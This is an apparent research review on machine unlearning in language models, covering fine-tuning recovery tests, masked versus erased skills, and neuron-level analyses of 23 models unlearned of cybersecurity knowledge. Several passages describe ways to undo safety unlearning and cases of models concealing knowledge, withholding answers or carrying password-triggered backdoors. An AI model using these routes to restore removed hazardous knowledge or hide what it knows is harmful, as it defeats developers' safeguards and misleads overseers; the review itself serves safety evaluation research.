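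RMU and gradient difference successfully lowered the scores, and random incorrect answers lowered them less. But every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on all three datasets from the original training. The rate somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. That would close 81% of the gap between chance and the original score, so the model would still have recovered most of the knowledge.

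Fine-tuning still brought back most of the dates when Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength on the Years questions until accuracy on other material fell to 25%. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published. A model protected by RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail, was no more resistant once they had tried enough learning rates and training lengths.

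For the birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%. In an earlier version of the experiment, fine-tuning had recovered the birthdays too. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger noticed that a few names in that version appeared more than once with different birth years. The corrected results contradict a claim in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Fabien Roger's post about the paper, that no method came close to halving the score after fine-tuning on any dataset.

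### A model that never knew and a model that certainly did

Deeb and Roger checked that the birthdays were independent by fine-tuning a model that had never learned any of them. Its best score on the held-out people was 31.2%. This is above the 25% expected from guessing, but they took the best score over several learning rates and six passes through the data, which tends to inflate the score by chance. With 157 questions, the standard deviation from guessing is about 3.5 percentage points.

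This control also gives a baseline for the low recovery rates. If the original model answered nearly all the birthday questions, a model that had never learned the birthdays would have a recovery rate of up to about 31%. A rate below 35% is therefore close to no recovery, so gradient difference may have erased most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse.

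They also built a model that certainly still had the knowledge, to check whether their test would detect it. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers, keeping the second half frozen, until the model answered 98% correctly. Then they froze the first half and ran gradient difference on the second, so whatever the first half had learned about the birthdays had to survive. To make the knowledge harder to bring back, they also trained the model to keep answering questions about other invented people, so it had to suppress some birthdays and not others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the people it was meant to forget and was 82% on the others. Fine-tuning on $T$ quickly raised the 35% to 83%.

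The birthdays returned when gradient difference could change only the later layers, but most of them didn't when it could change the whole model, probably because it then altered the stored facts themselves. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments also used different retain sets and training settings.

### What corresponds to Gray

The held-out test comes close to checking for a memory trace, though neither Deeb and Roger nor Martin and Deutscher made the comparison. Training a model on the facts in $V$ would be like Gray telling Kent about his accident, because it would supply the details the model later repeats. Training on $T$ is more like mentioning the beach. It may get the model to answer, but $T$ contains none of the years in question, so if the model gets most of them right, its earlier training must have left something that helps produce the answers.

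Savings fall between these cases. When Ebbinghaus recited a list on the second day, he had just read all the syllables again. The trace shortened his relearning, but his recitation also depended on the rereading. A short relearning time can therefore show that a trace exists, even though the final recitation isn't clearly a case of remembering.

The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning is a much bigger intervention than a remark about a beach. Six passes through 628 questions change the weights, so the model being tested is no longer exactly the one that unlearning produced. Martin and Deutscher's condition also applies to one memory at a time. An accuracy of 80% on $V$ shows that the model has kept many of the facts, but some of its correct answers will be guesses, and we can't tell which from the score.

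### Leaks, habits and holes

The argument holds only if the facts in $T$ don't reveal those in $V$. The original WMDP was unsuitable because two of its questions are about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger filtered its 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions down to 785, then read the most similar remaining pairs to check that they covered different facts. But they ran the control, which uses a model that had never learned the facts, only on the birthdays dataset. Running it on the others would require, for example, a version of Llama 3 that had never learned any 20th-century history. The 88% figure therefore depends partly on their judgement that the facts in those other datasets are independent.

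That judgement is reasonable. The options for the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, so a rough sense of the period isn't enough to pick the right one, and knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help. Fine-tuning might still teach a model which kinds of option tend to be right. The birthday control suggests that such patterns add little when a program chooses the years, but exam questions written by people may contain more of them. Even so, they are very unlikely to account for most of a recovery this large in all three datasets.

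If fine-tuning on $T$ restored only a general habit of answering questions, the model would still be guessing on the held-out facts, as it would after fine-tuning on harmless text. Deeb and Roger also give the original model the same fine-tuning before calculating the recovery rate, so any general improvement at multiple-choice questions should raise both models' scores.

A reader of Roger's post worried that the test might be too strict. If somebody cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model and left a hole of exactly that shape, a little training on the books might restore all of it, even though the facts had been gone. A reply doubts that such a model would be safe, because an attacker might be able to work out the facts from the hole. For example, if a developer replaced every fact with its opposite, anyone who noticed could reverse the answers. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the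 information in such a model was never removed, because its weights would still depend on what the books say. The worry is more serious for a connected story than for birthdays, since a few plot events can help a model guess the others even if it has retained nothing.

The test can also miss knowledge that is still there. Deeb and Roger expect that it might fail if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, because unblocking some facts would then do nothing for the rest. The discussion under Roger's post describes a worse case, in which a model resists fine-tuning and gives hazardous information only when the prompt contains a secret password. A tester without the password would find nothing and conclude that the information was gone. High accuracy on $V$ is strong evidence of masking, but low accuracy is weaker evidence of erasure, so we can be less sure that gradient difference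 erased the birthdays than that RMU masked the dates.

### Facts inside skills

Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't cover skills such as programming, because it would be hard to divide programming tasks into groups where learning one doesn't help with the others. But Roger argues that skills depend on information that a developer could remove. A model has to know Python's syntax to write Python, and certain patterns to write recursive functions, which call themselves. He thinks current models couldn't work out recursion from scratch, especially if they couldn't reason in writing, so removing those patterns should remove the skill.

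One reader replied that models seem to store memorised facts and learned skills in different kinds of circuit, so unlearning might affect them differently. Roger doesn't expect removal to stop a model that is allowed to help students with security exercises from using the same knowledge to help a criminal. He also doesn't expect it to stop a capable model from rediscovering missing information or picking it up from the prompt.

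His argument makes it plausible that some skills can be removed, but it doesn't provide a way to test whether they have been. A tester could perhaps hold out the arbitrary parts of a language, such as the names of its commands, since learning one name seldom reveals another. The general parts are much harder to separate, because someone who works through half the exercises in a Python course can do many of the others, even if they had never programmed before.

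## Removing skills rather than facts: counting, mathematics and code

A developer who wants to remove 500 birth years can check each one. Arithmetic has too many possible problems to list, so a tester has to sample them, and the sample may leave out forms in which the model still succeeds. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their held-out test doesn't cover skills.

Skills also overlap with abilities that the developer wants to keep. Writing a program takes counting, logic and English as well as Python, so damage to any of these will lower a coding score. A model may also rebuild a skill from what is left. A model that has lost multiplication but can still add can find 7 × 8 by adding seven eights, if it is allowed to write out its working. A tester who demands an immediate answer would conclude that multiplication was gone.

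Some researchers have therefore studied networks small enough for people to understand exactly what the skill consists of, where they can check whether the usual tests for a hidden skill give the right answer.

### A network built to count

For *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program that counts the a's in a string. They used a tool called Tracr to turn the program into the weights of a small network with the same basic design as a language model. They also trained other networks of about three million weights each to count letters and do four related tasks. Then they fine-tuned both kinds of network to count b's.

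They define a network as having a capability if a simple linear readout from at least one of its layers gives the right answer for every input in a specified range. A network that works out the number of a's but outputs something else still has the capability. Specifying a range lets a circuit built to add 8-bit numbers count as able to add, even though it gets larger sums wrong.

In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. A network could learn to count the b's in these strings by counting a's as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an old skill a wrapper. Accuracy at counting a's fell fastest in networks whose original training had rarely included counting b's, and the researchers examined these networks most closely.

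The researchers looked for the neurons (units of a layer, each with its own row of weights) whose removal would most improve the counting of a's. When the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought this skill back, while performance on the new task fell. In the compiled networks, deleting a single weight could raise accuracy at counting a's by over 60%. The networks still gave a range of answers afterwards, so they weren't just repeating one common number.

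Linear probes could also read the number of a's from the intermediate layers, usually about as well as before the fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence than the deletions, because a probe is trained on correct counts and may do some of the counting itself. The deletions also show that what blocked the skill was separate from what supported it, so it is natural to call the skill blocked, even though the block was inside the network.

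### How fast the counting came back

Jain and colleagues also retrained the networks to count a's. Those with plenty of earlier practice at counting b's recovered the skill within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little practice took about 3,000. A comparison network that had learned to count b's but never a's needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only with the larger of two learning rates.

If we take 4,500 steps as the length of first learning, relearning took between a third and 98% fewer steps. But relearning time can understate how much of a skill remains. Judged by that measure alone, the slow networks might seem to have lost most of the skill, yet deleting a few neurons revived counting in networks of the same kind.

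Most of this fine-tuning taught a new task, whereas unlearning is meant to remove an old one. To get closer to unlearning, Jain and colleagues trained some networks to give the number of b's when the prompt asked for a's. The old skill returned about as quickly as before, and probes could still read the number of a's. In another experiment, they gave a network three instructions that all meant "count", and used only one of them in fine-tuning. If the network had been trained enough on counting b's before fine-tuning, it still counted a's perfectly when given either of the other two instructions.

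These results are more useful because the tests did not always find a hidden skill. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a compiled network at a learning rate ten times higher than the one that had left the skill recoverable, retraining at low rates no longer revived the skill. The network had also stopped using the a's in the string as the original program did. However, the old computation survived even the high rate when it was useful for the new task. If every training string had one more b than a, the network kept using the a's.

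Counting letters is far simpler than programming, and these networks can't recover a lost skill by reasoning. Even so, the experiments give a reason to expect ordinary unlearning to produce wrappers, because it usually changes each weight only slightly.

### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test with models of 91 million weights that write children's stories from instructions. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists. In one version, they removed every story with a twist from the fine-tuning data and added the instruction "twist" to stories without one. They then trained this model on stories with twists, and did the same with a reference model whose earlier training data contained none.

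| Share of generated stories with a twist, % | Before | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to stop writing twists | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The two models start at the same level, and the one that used to write twists improves faster. But all these percentages match fractions of sixteen, so each may come from only sixteen stories. If so, the difference after 30 steps is nine stories versus five. The program that judged the stories was also wrong 8% of the time.

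The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. The fine-tuned models' loss fell within just 30 to 300 steps to a level that the reference model never reached. Probes also detected twists in the fine-tuned models' activations almost as well as in the original's, but this mainly shows that the models could still recognise a twist, which is only part of being able to write one.

### Reading a rule from the weights

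Jain and colleagues had to infer what remained in a trained network from how it reacted to deletions, probes and retraining. In even smaller networks, one can look at the stored knowledge directly. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to say whether a formula like this one is true:

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_5 \wedge x_6 \wedge x_7 \wedge x_8)$$

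Each $x$ is either true or false, $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". The formula is true if all the variables in at least one bracket are true. Kodama and colleagues treat each bracket, called a clause, as one piece of knowledge. In a trained network, some neurons have clearly positive weights on exactly the variables of one clause, so a researcher can read the learned clauses from the weights. Other neurons keep the network from answering "true" when the formula is false.

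The researchers removed one or two clauses by gradient ascent, the task-vector method or distillation. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the unwanted clause, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. In distillation, a new network with random weights learns to imitate the old one, using only data without the clause. The researchers tuned the methods on one setup until the network recognised none of the inputs that satisfied the unwanted clause but still recognised the others.

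They then compared the weights before and after, using a distance that is 0 when two sets of weights follow the same pattern and 1 when the patterns are unrelated. They also counted how many training steps the network needed to recognise 80% of the inputs that satisfied the removed clause again, stopping after 60 steps. The table gives results for formulas whose clauses share no variables.

| Method | Distance from original | Median steps, trained on the removed clause | Median steps, trained on other clauses | Never recovered on other clauses, % |
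|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 37 | 54 |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 | none recovered | 100 |

After gradient ascent and the task-vector method, the networks failed the test almost as if they had never learned the clause, but the pattern of weights that encoded it had hardly changed. Training on other clauses that shared no variables with it often brought the clause back. Training on clauses that did share variables brought it back more often, and always did so in the task-vector networks.

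The recovery figures count only correct recognitions, so a network that answered "true" more often regardless of the input would also score higher, even without recovering the clause. The distilled networks are some evidence against this explanation, since they had never trained on the removed clause and the same further training didn't make them recognise it. They aren't a perfect control, because their weights were arranged differently from the start.

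The distilled networks learned the clause in 17 steps when trained only on examples of it, but never within 60 steps when trained on a mixture of all the clauses. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new arrangement of weights has little room for an extra clause. Researchers have also used distillation to remove arithmetic from language models.

### Why unrelated training undoes the removal

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for recovery without relevant data. The removal might be so slight that almost any disturbance undoes it, or training on other clauses might push the weights back the way they came. To find out, they took the weights that link each neuron to a clause's variables and compared two lists of changes. The list $d_0$ is the difference between the network after removal and the original. The list $d_f$ is the difference between the network after removal and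 the same network after further training. They calculated

$$\frac{\|d_f^{\parallel}\|}{\|d_f\|}$$

where $d_f^{\parallel}$ is the part of $d_f$ that lies along the line of $d_0$, and the double bars mean length. Suppose two weights would have to change by 3 and 4 to return to their original values. If further training changes both by 1, the fraction is 0.99, because the network has moved almost straight back. If it changes them by 4 and −3, the fraction is 0.

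Training on other clauses gave average fractions of 0.98 or more for the removed clause, with both gradient ascent and the task-vector method. A random change would average about 0.42 for a clause of four variables and 0.29 for one of eight, so random drift can't explain the result.

It is less clear that the network was returning to something specific to that clause. The variables in a clause all have the same role, so removal probably lowers their weights by similar amounts, and any training that raised them together would score close to 1. The result fits the earlier finding that training on school mathematics restored a language model's biology knowledge, but Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

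### Switching off mathematics, Python and languages

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to remove whole skills from full-sized language models, ranging from Gemma-2B to Llama-3-70B, without training. They used GSM8K's school problems to represent mathematics, a set of short programming tasks called MBPP to represent Python, and questions about passages in seven languages to represent those languages.

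Their first method, Neuron Adjust, works on the number that a neuron receives before it produces its output. They recorded the average and spread of that number on the skill to remove, $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$, and on a skill to keep, $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$. While the model runs, the program checks whether a new value $v$ looks more typical of the unwanted skill. If so, it will probably replace $v$ with

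$$v_{\text{adjust}} = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

and the more typical $v$ is of the unwanted skill, the likelier the replacement. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on mathematics with a spread of 1, and 1 on Python with a spread of 0.5. A value of 5 is one spread above the mathematics average, so the program replaces it with 0.5, one spread below the Python average. In the tests on mathematics and Python, Li, Sun and Weng adjusted between 0.5% and 3% of the neurons, choosing those with the largest difference in averages.

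Key Space Detection uses the activations of many neurons together. The researchers ran the model on examples of the unwanted skill and recorded the average and spread of each neuron's activation in a layer. They then defined a box in which every neuron's activation differs from its average by no more than a chosen multiple of its spread. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box with a multiple of 15 to 20 contained nearly all the mathematics questions and none of the programming ones. If a new query falls inside the box, the program stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid."

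Key Space Detection reportedly cut performance on the unwanted skill by over 80% in most tests, while performance on other skills and MMLU fell by less than 10%. The method was also used on Llama-3-70B to remove mathematics and Python together.

| Llama-3-70B, score in % | Before | After | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 47.5 | 8.1 | 83 |
| Python (MBPP) | 61.1 | 0.5 | 99 |
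| General exam (MMLU) | 64.9 | 64.8 | under 1 |

Languages were harder for Neuron Adjust. It removed English, Spanish and Hindi fairly cleanly, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused a large drop in performance in at least one other language. Key Space Detection damaged other languages less and still substantially reduced performance in most of the target languages. MMLU scores fell by less than 5% whichever language the methods removed.

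That last result is odd, because MMLU is an exam in English and a model that had lost English couldn't have kept its score. The methods evidently removed something much narrower than a language, probably closer to the ability to answer questions laid out like those in the test set.

### Why a detector can only mask

Key Space Detection doesn't change the model's weights, although Li, Sun and Weng describe the Llama-3-70B result as "effectively erasing the learned skills". The detector uses the activations that a question produces, so the model must process the question first. Li, Sun and Weng place the check at the last layer, where the model has already done nearly all the computation for its next token. The program then discards the result. Anyone with a copy of the model can delete the check and fully restore the skill without retraining.

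Even a score of zero would not change this. The 0.5% score in Python is the share of programming tasks that get past the detector and that the model then solves. If the model does as well as usual on the questions that get through, a mathematics score of 8.1% means that the detector missed about 17% of them all. The method also guarantees that queries outside the box get exactly the original model's answers, which protects the other skills but also preserves the model's answers to any mathematics problem that falls outside.

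The detector is separate from the model, so it counts as a mask even if a mask can't be part of the thing it masks. Neuron Adjust is also an addition that someone can switch off, though it intervenes earlier and changes what the model computes. Either may still be good enough for a company that keeps its weights private.

### Deleting the neurons that code uses

Pochinkov and Schoots did change the weights. They gave every neuron a score by comparing its average activation, ignoring the sign, on computer code and on general text:

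$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{importance for code}}{\text{importance for general text} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a constant that prevents division by zero. They deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting their weights to zero, recalculated the scores, and repeated this up to 50 times. They recalculated because the remaining parts of a model often take over the function of deleted parts.

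In a model with 6.7 billion weights, reducing next-token prediction accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. When the loss on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder than removing code while keeping ordinary text, as one would expect, because skills in different programming languages overlap so much.

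The overlap may be greater between code and mathematics. When Li, Sun and Weng used this pruning method to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of their neurons. The two studies used different models and different material to be kept, so their results are compatible. But a developer can't assume that a skill that can be removed without harming performance on general text can also be removed without harming a related skill.

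Pochinkov and Schoots expect pruning to be more likely than other methods to eradicate a behaviour rather than mask it. This is more plausible for pruning than for a detector, because nobody can restore a deleted neuron from the pruned model alone. But they didn't retrain the pruned models to see how fast coding ability returned. If other parts of a model can take over from deleted ones, a little training might be enough to strengthen those parts.

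It is also unclear whether the pruned models lost knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text that looks like code. Testing how well they predict the next token of a program can't distinguish the two. A first test could be to ask a pruned model, in plain English, to describe the steps for sorting a list of names.

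## Twenty-three unlearned models examined neuron by neuron

Pochinkov and Schoots chose which neurons to delete by how strongly each one responded to code. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also considered what each neuron adds to a model's output. They examined 23 public versions of language models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide this knowledge rather than remove it. Their post appeared on a research blog run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but none of the 23 was an Anthropic commercial model.

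### What a neuron adds

A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. One part of each layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), contains thousands of neurons. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list that reaches the MLP, the list that leaves it is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \sum_i a_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, a single number that depends on the text, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the neuron's output vector, a list of numbers that training has fixed in the weights. A neuron can add more or less of its vector, or subtract it, but it can't add a different one.

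*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose vector makes the token "John" more likely. The neuron contributes "John" in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

Many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) cites a neuron that Anthropic described in 2023, which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons' outputs seem less mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

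Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He was commenting on a similar project at Goodfire. His doubt matters more for ruling out knowledge in a model than for finding it, since a researcher can find a fact without understanding every neuron.

### Scoring the text instead of the letter

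Shone and Dunlap tested the models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. On the usual letter test, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the texts of the four answers. The probability of an answer $s$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, given the question $q$, is

$$P(s \mid q) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

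Suppose a four-option question asks for the capital of Australia, and an unlearned model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.0004, "Sydney" 0.0002, and the other two options less. The model would hardly ever write "Canberra", because almost all of its probability is on other text, but "Canberra" still ranks first of the four.

Both 新智元 and Infobae report that in 14 of the 23 models, the correct text ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. This test has some advantages over those that retrain a model or search for a clever prompt. It doesn't change the weights, so it can't teach the model anything, and it needs no automatic judge to decide whether a vague reply is correct. It also separates knowing an answer from attaching the right letter to it, a step that unlearning may have disrupted.

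The correct answer could also rank first because it reads more naturally than the wrong ones. A model never trained on cybersecurity would show how often that happens, but neither report mentions such a comparison. Natural wording could easily raise the share of correct answers above 25%, but it would have to be a very strong clue to raise it above half in 14 models.

### Noise that one subject sets off

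The methods with the best results on the letter test work much like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. In models unlearned with these methods, some neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text, but their activity stayed low on other text, according to Infobae. The extra activity disrupts the calculation of the answer.

In a small example with two numbers per token, the useful part of the residual stream is $(1, 3)$ for one question and $(3, 1)$ for another. A neuron with output vector $(2, -1)$ and activation 0.1 changes these to $(1.2, 2.9)$ and $(3.2, 0.9)$, which are still easy to tell apart. If unlearning raises the activation to 10, the vectors become $(21, -7)$ and $(23, -9)$. Later layers rescale each vector to a standard length before using it. At length 1, these two are $(0.95, -0.32)$ and $(0.93, -0.36)$, so the next layer receives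 almost the same input for both questions. The difference between the questions remains, but it is now a small part of the signal.

RMU trains the model to do something very similar. Shone and Dunlap found that methods can produce a subject-wide trigger of this kind and do well on the standard test because of it.

The test may even favour such triggers. An unlearning method trains on a collection of documents, but the test covers a whole subject, including facts that may not be in any of the documents. A method that erased exactly the facts in the documents would leave the model able to answer questions about the others, so its score could stay well above 25%. A block on anything that looks like cybersecurity would cover all the questions.

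Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap think a method that truly erased the information might do badly on today's tests. They also suspect that a trained model may be unable to forget all the cybersecurity knowledge outside the listed data. They suggest keeping hazardous knowledge separate from the start of training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) does this with modules that a developer can switch off.

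### Answers that form and then disappear

In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, by contrast, the answer seems to form in the middle layers, and later layers suppress it just before the output. 新智元 reports that unlearning amplified a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. Their activations became 3 to 50 times as large, and with TAR up to several hundred times as large.

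Because these neurons respond to everything, they also impair the model on other subjects. This fits Łucki and colleagues' finding that their NPO model lost more general ability than their RMU model. Late suppression could also explain why the logit lens, which reads answers from a model's intermediate layers, was the only test in which NPO wasn't the most resistant method.

One might also expect late suppression from gradient ascent and NPO, because they penalise only the probability of the unwanted output. An adjustment near the output can lower that probability without changing the earlier calculation.

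### A few dozen neurons out of 460,000

Shone and Dunlap also tried to reverse the unlearning. In several models, they returned a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning (one of the tested models had about 460,000), and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Restoring neurons chosen at random had almost no effect.

The researchers' own work on how models store facts makes it unlikely that they were copying knowledge back from the original model. They tested 18 facts, and for 15 of them they had to alter between 44 and 273 neurons to remove the fact, as 新智元 reports. When they interfered with the neurons that a model used to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it replaced García Márquez with Borges, another famous Latin American writer. If removing a single fact usually means altering dozens or hundreds of neurons, the few dozen neurons here are unlikely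 to contain a large body of knowledge about cyberattacks, and were more likely producing the block.

The random control is useful but fairly easy to pass. Unlearning may have barely changed most neurons, and restoring those would have little effect regardless of their function. A harder control would restore neurons that are unrelated to the block but that unlearning changed just as much.

Removing a single direction from the activations had a larger effect. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning shifted the models' activations in a common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed only that shift for K-FADE and CUT, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%, according to 新智元. CUT is presumably the method that Li and colleagues announced with the early version of WMDP.

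A single direction can't contain all the separate answers, so whatever picks out the correct one must still be in the model. The same reasoning applies to Łucki and colleagues' similar experiment with RMU.

### The nine other models

Nine models didn't rank the correct text first on most of the questions they used to get right, but they shouldn't all be counted as successful erasures. K-FADE and CUT started between 32% and 47%, and removing one direction raised them well above 50%. If 新智元's figures for these methods use the same measure as the count of 14, much of the knowledge in some of the nine was also only masked.

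The halfway mark is also harder to reach than it looks, because some of a model's original correct answers were lucky guesses. Zephyr-7B scored 44% on cybersecurity before unlearning. If it picked at random whenever it lacked the knowledge to answer, it had the knowledge for about 25% of the questions and guessed another 19% correctly. If those guesses come out right only a quarter of the time under the new scoring, the model would have to keep nearly 60% of its original knowledge to rank the correct text first on half of the questions it originally got right. The real figure is probably lower, because a model's guesses are not random and it will often pick the same option again.

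The figure of 14 out of 23 counts versions of models rather than independent methods, so it doesn't mean that 61% of unlearning methods fail. The models all had public weights, and the questions came from one benchmark on one subject. Infobae points out that Shone and Dunlap didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. Ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is much easier than writing a working exploit. Inc. Russia adds that the results don't prove that complete removal is impossible.

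### A lie detector for models

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) classifies RMU and NPO as erasure. Its method adapts the Concealed Information Test, a forensic procedure. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several invented ones and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one. Dingeto looks for a comparable difference in a model's activations.

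He gives the model a question with its options and records the activations at the last token of each option. For questions that the model is known to answer correctly, he subtracts the average for the wrong options from the activations for the right one, then averages the differences:

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(\mathbf{x}_{q,\text{right}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{q,\text{wrong}}\right)$$

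$K$ is the set of known questions, and $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction that tends to separate right options from wrong ones. For a new question, the method scores each option by how far its activations point along $\mathbf{w}$ and takes the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises.

The method worked well when the model had the knowledge but gave wrong answers. Dingeto instructed eight models to answer falsely, and the readout still found the correct option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, it found the correct option 28% to 40% of the time. He also trained a model to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the readout found the correct option 85% of the time. On two models that other researchers had altered to withhold answers, it did so 90% and 93% of the time.

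Unlearned models gave very different results.

| Model and method | Correct option found before unlearning, % | After, % | On questions it never knew, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, RMU | 85 | 39 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU | 85 | 36 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | 85 | 38 | 35 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 91 | 46 | not given |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 91 | 51 | not given |

Dingeto calls the result for NPO on Zephyr-7B a partial drop. He also used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-9B. The readout for cybersecurity fell to 34%, below the 42% for questions the model hadn't known, while biology fell from 91% to 68% and chemistry from 76% to 51%. He describes this effect as specific to the subject. Only cybersecurity was lost completely, but the drops in biology and chemistry were also substantial.

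### Two definitions of erasure

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Dingeto calls knowledge concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and erased if none can. He accepts that a little fine-tuning may restore knowledge he counts as erased. Shone and Dunlap ask whether the facts are still in the model. If the facts are intact but blocked in a way no prompt can undo, Dingeto would call them erased, while Shone and Dunlap would call them hidden.

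Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the biology score of their RMU and NPO models just by placing text before the questions. Even by Dingeto's definition, then, unlearning largely concealed the skill in at least those two models, unless the only prompts that count are those a tester would ordinarily try.

The measurements also differ. Dingeto reads a model's activations, the values it computes while processing a question, but the model's facts are stored in its weights. If noise in an early layer stops later layers from retrieving an answer, no activation will contain that answer, even though the stored facts haven't changed. The post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes RMU as adding a lot of "junk" to the residual stream when the model processes hazardous text. Removing the junk restored a significant part of the knowledge, but not all of it.

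Dingeto argues that the readout still worked, because it scored 75% on a positive control. That makes a general fault unlikely. But his results for another model, Gemma-3, show that a few very large activations can badly distort the readout. It found the correct option 38.9% of the time before he rescaled the activations and 73.5% afterward. RMU works by producing unusually large activations, so a low reading after RMU is hard to interpret without first removing the noise.

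The results for NPO are harder to reconcile. Dingeto's readout works best in a model's middle layers, where Shone and Dunlap think an NPO model still forms its answers, so it should detect them. On Qwen2.5-7B it detected almost nothing. However, the two studies used different models, and Dingeto tested Qwen on biology while Shone and Dunlap tested cybersecurity. Dingeto also notes that the unlearned versions of Qwen and Zephyr, which he got from elsewhere, had lost more than they were supposed to. A heavily damaged model might not form the answer at all. Comparing the answer-text scores and Dingeto's readout on the same NPO model would show whether the two methods disagree.

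### When a readout shows usable knowledge

A successful readout may not reflect what the model has learned, because the probe may have learned the task itself. A classifier with thousands of adjustable numbers can find patterns in almost any activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for probes that predict properties such as a word's part of speech. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A probe is better evidence about the model when it does well on the real task and badly on this control task.

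Dingeto didn't use arbitrary labels, but other features of his experiment answer much of this objection. He needed only ten known questions to find a direction that identified the correct option 82% of the time, and so few could hardly teach a probe the answers to the rest. His scores for unknown questions show how well the method does when the model doesn't know the answer. For the model he had trained to answer wrongly, a version of the method that used only the wording of the options found the correct one 30% of the time, compared with 82% for a version that used the activations.

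Information can also be present in the activations without influencing the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes detect correlations rather than causes. Researchers can look for a cause by changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes. When Dingeto added his direction to the activations of a wrong option, Gemma-2-9B chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction for the option's letter had no effect.

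The direction evidently affects the model's choice, but in four out of five cases the model didn't choose the option Dingeto pushed. He doesn't claim that the model needs this direction to answer, and his attempt to show that it does by removing the direction was inconclusive. He also ran this test on questions the model knew the answers to, so it doesn't show how an unlearned model would respond.

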